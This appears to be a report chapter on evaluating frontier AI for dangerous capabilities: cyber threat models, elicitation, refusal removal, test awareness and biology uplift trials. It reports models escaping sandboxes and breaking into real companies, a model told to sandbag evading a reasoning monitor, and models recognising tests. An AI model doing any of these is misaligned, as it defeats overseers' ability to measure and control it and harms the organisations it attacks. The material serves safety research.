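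For manipulation, OpenAI prefers to monitor how people use a model after release, arguing in its legal framework that this suits influence campaigns better than testing beforehand. This seems reasonable for harm that builds up slowly and leaves time to respond. Google DeepMind also cites the slower pace of manipulation when it recommends only moderate security. Monitoring would be a poor safeguard against a model helping someone build a nuclear weapon, because it could detect the help too late.

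OpenAI's threat model had not entirely missed the danger behind the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Next to its High threshold for cybersecurity, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 warns about models that can also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI wrote there that a model able to bypass monitoring or sandboxing (running a program in a sealed-off environment) could compromise the company's ability to deal with every other risk. The agents in the break-in later escaped such an environment.

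OpenAI had described the danger but misjudged where it would appear. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In Walker and colleagues' terms, this was a known scenario that people had judged too unlikely in that setting, rather than a case of total ignorance.

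Long-range autonomy was a research category at the time because of the "measurable" rule, but moving it to the tracked list would not by itself have switched on the monitoring. OpenAI wrote its testing requirements mainly for models it was about to deploy, and this model was in the middle of a test. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory whenever it trains or evaluates any model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol with tools.

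### Putting numbers on a threat

A threat model in words can show that an attack is possible, but not how likely it is or how much an AI would add. Several research groups have tried to estimate both. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) begins with one scenario. A criminal group sends targeted phishing messages to staff at an S&P 500 company, installs malware, gains administrator rights, then steals data or money or demands a ransom.

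The study divides this story into six components. Some are quantities, and each of the others is the probability that the attackers complete a step, given that they have completed the earlier ones. This gives experts narrower questions than how dangerous an AI is in general, which few people could sensibly estimate. A security specialist can at least attempt to say how often attackers who are already inside a network would gain administrator rights, and how much an AI with a certain benchmark score would help them.

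*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the study of nine attack scenarios, connects such estimates in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each point, or node, stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects another. Benchmark scores feed into the nodes for the steps of the attack. They also feed into nodes for key quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each successful attack. The study assumes that an attack fails if any step fails, and it asks experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. For an attack with *n* steps, the overall probability is:

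P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step *n*, given step *n* − 1)

Modest disagreements about each step of an attack become large when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five steps. If one expert gives each step an 80 percent chance and another gives each 60 percent, the first expects 33 percent of attacks to succeed and the second expects 8 percent, a difference of about four times. They could also disagree about how many attackers there are and what each attack costs. This may partly explain why the study's estimates spread out as the assumed AI became more capable, though experts also have less experience with such systems.

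The model also assumes that certain steps are necessary, so its estimate will be too low if an AI finds a way to skip one. The study calculates the expected yearly losses if attackers had an AI that reached the top of the chosen benchmarks. Once a real AI reaches that ceiling, further improvement can't raise its scores and therefore can't raise the estimate. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that AIs can reach this ceiling quickly.

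Jackson and colleagues want developers to use Bayesian networks for the thresholds themselves. They would break a phrase such as "a dramatic shift in the threat landscape" into variables, each with a few states and a probability for each state. Where data are scarce, experts would supply the probabilities, and a more confident expert's opinion would count as a larger set of observations. New evidence about one variable would change the probabilities of the others. In a network about phishing, proof that an AI writes more convincing messages would raise the estimated rate of successful attacks.

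Their own phishing example identifies variables, such as the realism of messages and the degree of automation, and suggests evidence for each, but it does not calculate a risk. In one 2024 experiment, a fully automated system persuaded 54 percent of its targets to click on a link, the same rate as human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. A 2022 model put the human experts' rate at 30 percent and had AI matching it only under optimistic assumptions about AI progress. The 54 and 30 percent figures come from different settings and are not directly comparable. But AI matched human experts in the experiment about two years after the modellers had treated that outcome as the far end of the range.

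### Do the numbers reduce the doubt?

Threat models mostly display uncertainty, which shrinks only when somebody runs an experiment, but displaying it is still useful. Two people who disagree about whether an AI is "dangerous" may find that they agree on four steps of an attack and differ only on the fifth. If the model is a network, analysts can also vary one estimate at a time to see which most affects the result, and so which experiment is most worth paying for.

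Merging experts' estimates can also hide disagreement among them. Jackson and colleagues report that experts often disagree about how severe theoretical threats are, and they propose merging the experts' views into one probability distribution. If half of a panel gives an attack a 5 percent chance and the other half gives it 60 percent, the average is 32.5 percent, which no one on the panel believes. A company leader who sees only the average would not learn that the panel was split, presumably over how the attack works. The leader needs the separate estimates and the reasons for them.

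Data could settle some of these arguments for cyberattacks, because security firms and governments have recorded ordinary incidents for years. But there are few records of attacks that used AI, and Jackson and colleagues caution that industry reports may exaggerate a threat to sell protection against it. They suggest checking a finished network against real events, for instance by testing whether it would have predicted the two campaigns of 2025 from earlier data. A network for biological weapons would have far fewer events to check against, so its numbers would still come largely from expert opinion.

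None of this helps with a danger that the scenarios leave out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is about people who use an AI to attack others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no human attacker behind them, so the total would not have included that break-in.

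## How do testers know they have drawn out all the model can do?

A lab can test for the right danger and still misjudge how capable its model is, as OpenAI did with the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Capability tests tend to underestimate models, because completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more time.

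*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does well on a representative set of tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring out that performance. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so testers may ask a model to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French-English dictionary. One good prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, but to show that it lacks the ability, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can list them all. OpenAI therefore describes its results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as a lower bound.

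The argument only works if the test is sound. Contamination can raise a score, and so can clues in the test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one was right from an identifier in the test environment that contained the words "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason.

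### Removing refusals

A refusal counts as a wrong answer unless testers correct for it, and the correction can raise a model's score above an indicative threshold. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, below OpenAI's threshold of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as correct, the score rose to 90 percent.

The difference is 16 questions, and Astra would have needed to get ten of them right to reach the threshold. OpenAI's method is deliberately generous, whereas SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of the calculation. That would give about 86 percent on these 60 questions, so Astra reaches the threshold under either method.

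A "helpful-only" version of a model, trained to almost never refuse, can score lower than the ordinary version. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gap may be due to chance, or the extra training may have reduced the model's skill. OpenAI reports whichever result is higher.

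### Better prompts and tools

A review of other researchers' results gives a rough measure of how much people can add to a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much extra training would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing *C* does as well, once it has the technique, as a plain model trained with a larger amount *C′*. Then:

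compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved a model as much as increasing its training compute more than 5 times would, and many matched an increase of more than 20 times. Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools matched an increase of more than 20 times on some benchmarks, for about 0.1 percent of the original training cost. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt required no training and matched an increase of more than 26 times on one language benchmark, though less on others. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, and many of the gains were confined to one kind of task. But the low cost meant that many people besides the developer could make a model more dangerous after its release.

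Developers have since built some of these techniques into their models. Users in 2023 had to ask a model to think step by step, but Astra learned in training to reason at length before it answers. A test of Astra therefore starts from a higher level than a test of a 2023 model without these techniques. Further techniques may still improve Astra's results, since the techniques of 2023 also built on one another.

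### More computing time and more attempts

Much of the recent evidence concerns how long a model may work before the tester stops it. Testers usually set this limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular published results from raising the limit on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. An average run at the top budget cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which many criminals could afford.

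AISI then had to revise its estimate of how fast AI models are improving at hacking. It measures this by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that, for models from the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens. For the most capable models, the larger budget raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

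The 14-hour estimate is shaky because it extrapolates beyond the data. AISI noted in May 2026 that the longest task in the suite would take a person 12 hours. By then the two newest models were completing nearly all the longest tasks even on the small budget, so to test them, AISI needed harder tasks more than bigger budgets.

A tight token limit can lead testers to underestimate a model. In The Last Ones, a simulated network intrusion that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. A lab that stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded that no model could complete the task.

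Long runs may help more in hacking than in most other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tried the same approach in other fields, with six models on five benchmarks. They gave each run 5 million to 30 million tokens and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right. They also compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except that HealthBench's first figure is in points on its own scoring scale. The columns overlap, so the gains cannot be added together.

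| Benchmark | Budget raised above the usual level | Repeated submissions | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

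The gains in the first column are small for the two software benchmarks partly because testers already start with high limits, up to 7 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath figures rest on only twelve problems. Even so, the best method clearly differs between benchmarks, and a tester who tried only longer runs would have missed most of the available gain in medicine.

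On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 points when it was not. Whether a test should fairly include this feedback depends on the attacker, because a hacker can run an exploit and immediately see whether it works, while a novice trying to grow a pathogen can't check the result instantly.

Scoring raises a similar problem. McFadyen and colleagues scored each run by its best answer. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest in medicine, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. The headline score therefore overstates how much the model would help a user who cannot recognise a good answer.

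### What an attacker could match

How much testers should draw out depends heavily on whether the attacker in the threat model has the model's weights, because the developer published them or someone stole them.

| Method | Attacker using the developer's service | Attacker with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and scaffolding | Yes, within what the service allows | Yes |
| More attempts and longer runs | Yes, at a price, and the developer may notice | Yes, on hardware that the developer cannot see |
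| Removing refusals | In part, through jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces | Yes, through further training |
| Further training | Only if the developer offers it, and under the developer's rules | Yes, given money, data and skill |

A helpful-only test can overstate what most outsiders could get from a model that stays on the developer's computers. When a model's weights are public, the same test is not enough. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says a developer should also test for the ways someone could feasibly modify such a model.

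Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it trained the model as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could not have built the model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it further on specialist questions while it used a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges with a command line and a browser.

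Biology scores rose substantially. On a set of long questions about making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused, and the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. OpenAI had placed o3, an earlier closed model, below the High threshold.

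Hacking scores barely changed. The original model never refused these tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. Without hints, every model scored zero on simulated networks. Extra attempts helped on the hardest standalone challenges, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but so many failures on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

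OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field, and the company released the weights. The test was serious because the team used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could equal. Wallace and colleagues still list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, their scaffolding was simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Anyone who downloaded the weights can keep trying to improve on these points for years.

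### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well. If it can tell a test from real use, it might behave differently in the test or do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

When asked, models are quite good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each of the three companies that make the closed models, the newest model did best.

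A model may have that ability but seldom use it unprompted. According to the trade site Forkast, the testing group Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises other research that also found little effect when reasoning models say they are being tested. It also cites an experiment in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities.

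*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested. Test awareness is a bigger problem for alignment tests than for capability tests. An alignment result is spoiled if the model behaves well because it suspects a test, whereas the model would have to hide something it can do to spoil a capability result.

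OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

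This does not show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to, and there is still little evidence that models sandbag on capability tests unprompted. Labs do look for it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had another model read 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests and grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy or signs that the tested model was considering either. The check works only if sandbagging leaves traces in the transcript, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that newer models can leave very few.

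### How much effort is enough?

One sign that testers have done enough is a plateau, where more computing stops raising the score. McFadyen and colleagues measure it by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. On AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so they are lower bounds even for this one method. The rule is also sensitive to chance. Each model makes 355 attempts, five per task. Two successes in the second half of the token budget would give a growth of 1.9, which counts as still rising, but one would give 0.9, a plateau.

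A clear plateau can also mislead, because a model that has stopped improving with one way of using more compute may still improve with another. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, but the same models gained 14 points from repeated submissions and 28 from splitting the budget into ten runs. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which extra compute stops helping a model complete harder tasks. Testers could then recognise when a low score was due to the budget, but they could still miss gains from a method they had not tried.

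Labs can also bring in other teams. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends some separation between the people who build a model and those who assess it, along with varied prompts and repeated runs. Outsiders may think of methods that insiders missed, and they have less reason to hope for a low score. AISI and Irregular used separate sets of tasks and both found that long runs helped, which is more convincing than a result from either set alone. But visiting teams often have little time. In its work on Astra, AISI could not complete its planned tests of how well monitors can follow the model when it works as an agent. Teams that use similar scaffolding and prompts may also agree because they share a blind spot.

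Testers can check their methods more directly by practising on models whose hidden abilities are known. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skill without it. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often restored most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. With poor examples, recovery stayed incomplete however many were used. This is worrying for the most advanced abilities, because people can't write good examples of work beyond human ability.

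Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran the exercise as a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and gave the three honest ones odd habits to confuse the search. The other team had to find the two underperforming models. After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal activity, it classified one of the five models correctly, having missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones.

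In a second round, the searchers could also train the models. Training on one correct example of a test question restored full performance in both models that were hiding their abilities, but examples from other tests did not work. The searchers still got only two of the five right, because the training sometimes improved honest models as well. When a score goes up after training, testers often cannot tell whether they have uncovered a skill or taught one. This can lead to a false alarm about a closed model, but it hardly matters for a model with public weights, since an attacker could do the same training.

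These successes may owe a lot to how poorly the abilities were hidden. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained to hide an ability behind a password may give it up more easily than one that underperforms for reasons of its own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same objection and describes models built to resist first prompting and then training. A method that works on those would deserve more trust. But researchers can check the result only because they hid the ability themselves. Nobody has a list of what a newly trained model can do, and a method that recovers every ability people have deliberately hidden might fail on one that became hidden by accident.

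Testers can defend a narrower conclusion, that an attacker with a stated budget, set of skills and level of access would be unlikely to do much better than they did. This conclusion becomes less reliable over time as computing gets cheaper and people share better scaffolding. Davidson and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers allow for such gains with a "safety buffer", introducing protections before a model reaches the level of capability they believe to be dangerous.

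## How well do test tasks stand in for real-world harm?

Even when testers draw out everything a model can do, they have measured it only on their own tasks. Psychologists, who cannot observe traits such as personality directly, use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, separating the phenomenon that interests researchers from the task, the scoring and the final claim. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and a model scores when its answer exactly matches the correct one. A model that had memorised the answers would score well without reasoning.

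A test can leave out part of the real activity, or demand something that the real activity does not. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, counts both among the major threats to validity in AI evaluation. An omission usually makes a model look more capable than it is. For example, a written virology exam leaves out the handling of living cells, so a model can pass it and still be little use to someone working in a laboratory. Extra demands usually lead a test to understate what a model can do. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a set format, so a model that knows the answer can still fail. Comparing a model with experts can also make it look less dangerous than it is, because a model that does worse than an expert may still be a great help to a novice.

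### Written tests and laboratory work

In biology, the test tasks are far removed from real-world harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that novices who want to make a biological weapon mainly lack laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how gained from practice rather than reading). OpenAI tests for this with four sets of written questions. On one, a model must pick every true statement about a virology experiment and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5 percent. On another, about mistakes that scientists had planted in their own laboratory protocols, Sol scored 48.0 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for an expert at the 80th percentile. The GPT-5.6 models fell short of the expert level on only one of the four sets. But none of these tests involves hands-on laboratory work,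 and OpenAI accepts that trials in real laboratories could change its conclusion.

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest such trial in the summer of 2025. It gave novices access to a fully equipped laboratory but no teaching or protocols. One group, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling two rings of DNA, and using cells to produce a virus. Together, these tasks model the route from a genetic sequence to a working virus.

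*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices problems to solve in writing or on a computer, with AI models of the same generation. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better.

| | Laboratory trial | Written and computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 novices, 47 of them with a technical background |
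| Time | 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Assignment | Random | Random for the 47; the other ten alternated between AI and no AI |
| Main result | 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without it completed all three core tasks | Novices with AI were more accurate |
| Ratio (95 percent interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

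One ratio is based on how many people finished a long sequence of work, and the other on how accurate answers were. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids calling such research "uplift" studies partly because the term doesn't specify which quantity was estimated. Still, similar models made a large difference to novices on written tasks and no clear difference in the laboratory.

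AI's effect on written tasks may be fairly new. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. In one, OpenAI found at most a mild gain from GPT-4 among 100 participants, too small to distinguish from chance. In the other, the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI. By contrast, novices using AI in Zhang and colleagues' study beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

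The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The interval is so wide that AI could have cut the novices' success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

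The AI group made more partial progress. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues later pooled all the trial's tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate probably describes the effect of mid-2025 models better than the main result does, but it deserves less trust than one from a planned analysis.

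### Why the novices gained so little

One explanation is that novices cannot tell good advice from bad and do not know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory technique by watching it. Some participants also made limited use of the AI models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, but heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often outperformed novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

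The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's transcripts and notebooks. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a bank of 17, which they could do on a computer with no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong fragments and went on to use those. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right fragments in their last attempt, only 29 of those also used a suitable method, and twelve people succeeded.

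The success rate is 21 percent (12 of 56) or 41 percent (12 of 29), depending on who is counted, and the lower rate makes manual skill look like the main obstacle. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and they had succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because the people who found the right fragments may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift, so a lab should not use the 2025 result to clear a newer model.

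Even a randomised trial in a real laboratory is only a proxy for real-world misuse. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. If so, the trial was harder than what some attackers would face. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR (2026), concedes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

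AI models working alone also tend to do worse as the tasks become more realistic. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, asked seven models to choose specialised software for biological jobs. Many scored around 80 percent when the question only described a function. Every model did worse when the question was part of a design scenario, and refusals did not fully explain the drop. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of real laboratory work up to each of 20 decision points and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 40.8 percent of the marking criteria. However, one-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the relevant knowledge, so a low score on such a test offers little reassurance if an attacker knows enough to supply the hint.

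### Hacking exercises and real companies

Testers can get closer to the real activity in cybersecurity, because they can install much of the software that attackers target. A practice challenge still differs from an attack, because whoever sets it knows that it contains a flaw, while a real attacker may be searching for one that isn't there. A simulated network requires the model to link many steps, but the testers choose the layout and the defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees.

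A model may be able to carry out parts of an attack but not the whole. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra could find flaws and pieces of working attacks, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by themselves. Astra later did both. A benchmark that scored only the pieces would have made Sol and Terra look more dangerous than they were.

Anthropic also does not treat high scores as conclusive. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists tests including ExploitBench and one based on the Firefox browser. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the newer model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Yet Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

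The most direct evidence on this question in 2026 came from accidents during testing. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN reported a similar break-in by a Meta model in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The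 Indian Express reported break-ins by a Google model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These targets were real companies, so their realism isn't in question. The incidents prove that the models could break into some organisations without a human directing the attack at those organisations. They don't show how often such an attempt would succeed, because the targets weren't chosen as a representative sample and a failed attempt is less likely to come to light than a successful one.

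The incidents also suggest how a cyber test can underestimate a model. Testers usually assign the target, whereas a real attacker can try many organisations and settle for the weakest. A model that fails against every hardened system may therefore still be able to break into ordinary companies. This matters more for threat models such as ransom attacks, where a criminal only needs a badly defended target, than for OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns hardened ones.

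The incidents gave Anthropic doubts about how its models behave as well as what they can do. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

### Benchmark scores and the pace of research

A developer can observe AI's effect on AI research more directly, since much of it would appear in the company's own work. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic while the company was developing the model, and whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate it now. Records of past work can help answer the first question, but the second requires a forecast. METR relied mainly on the model's performance on long, difficult tasks. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks,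 including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

High scores on such tasks do not translate directly into faster research. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast as before, while the rest continues at the old pace. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

As a hypothetical example, if coding takes up half of research time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the pace, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

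Anthropic therefore looks at the pace of development itself. It reports that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of that pace attributable to AI, and that outside testing was consistent with its assessment. Attribution is hard because a lab may also speed up by hiring more people or buying more computing power, and Anthropic cannot be compared with a version of itself that works without AI.

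Randomised trials can provide that comparison for individual tasks. Hong and colleagues note that trials in software development, education and political persuasion have often produced results that were surprising given the benchmarks. But a trial that times programmers on separate tasks leaves out much of what determines a company's pace, such as how it divides its computing power among projects.

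### When models top the test

Biology benchmarks have weaknesses, but they used to help AI developers rule out danger, because a model that scored far below experts was probably not yet much help in a laboratory. Now that models outscore the experts, the benchmarks can no longer rule out danger. They can't establish it either, because the 2025 trial showed that a high score may mean little for practical laboratory work. METR dates the change to early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

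A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones, which can happen well below a perfect score. OpenAI suspects that two of its four tests for the High biology threshold are saturated, because the GPT-5.6 models scored lower on them than the older GPT-5.5. But Sol scored only 48.0 percent on one of the two, which would be a strange ceiling unless many of the questions it missed are faulty or unanswerable. Chance, which OpenAI also mentions, seems a simpler explanation for the lower score on that test.

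Saturation can affect some questions in a benchmark but not others. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, but others still distinguished between models, and recent gains were mostly in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. An overall average can hide these gains because it includes questions that every model already answers correctly.

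The newest results are hard to interpret. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. Either the models' progress in biology has slowed, or test scores are already too close to the maximum to show further progress.

The decision then depends more on expert judgement. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could not substitute for the rare specialists described in its threshold for novel weapons, partly because the model still had several of the weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Scores can help identify a weakness, but experts have to decide whether it would stop an attacker.

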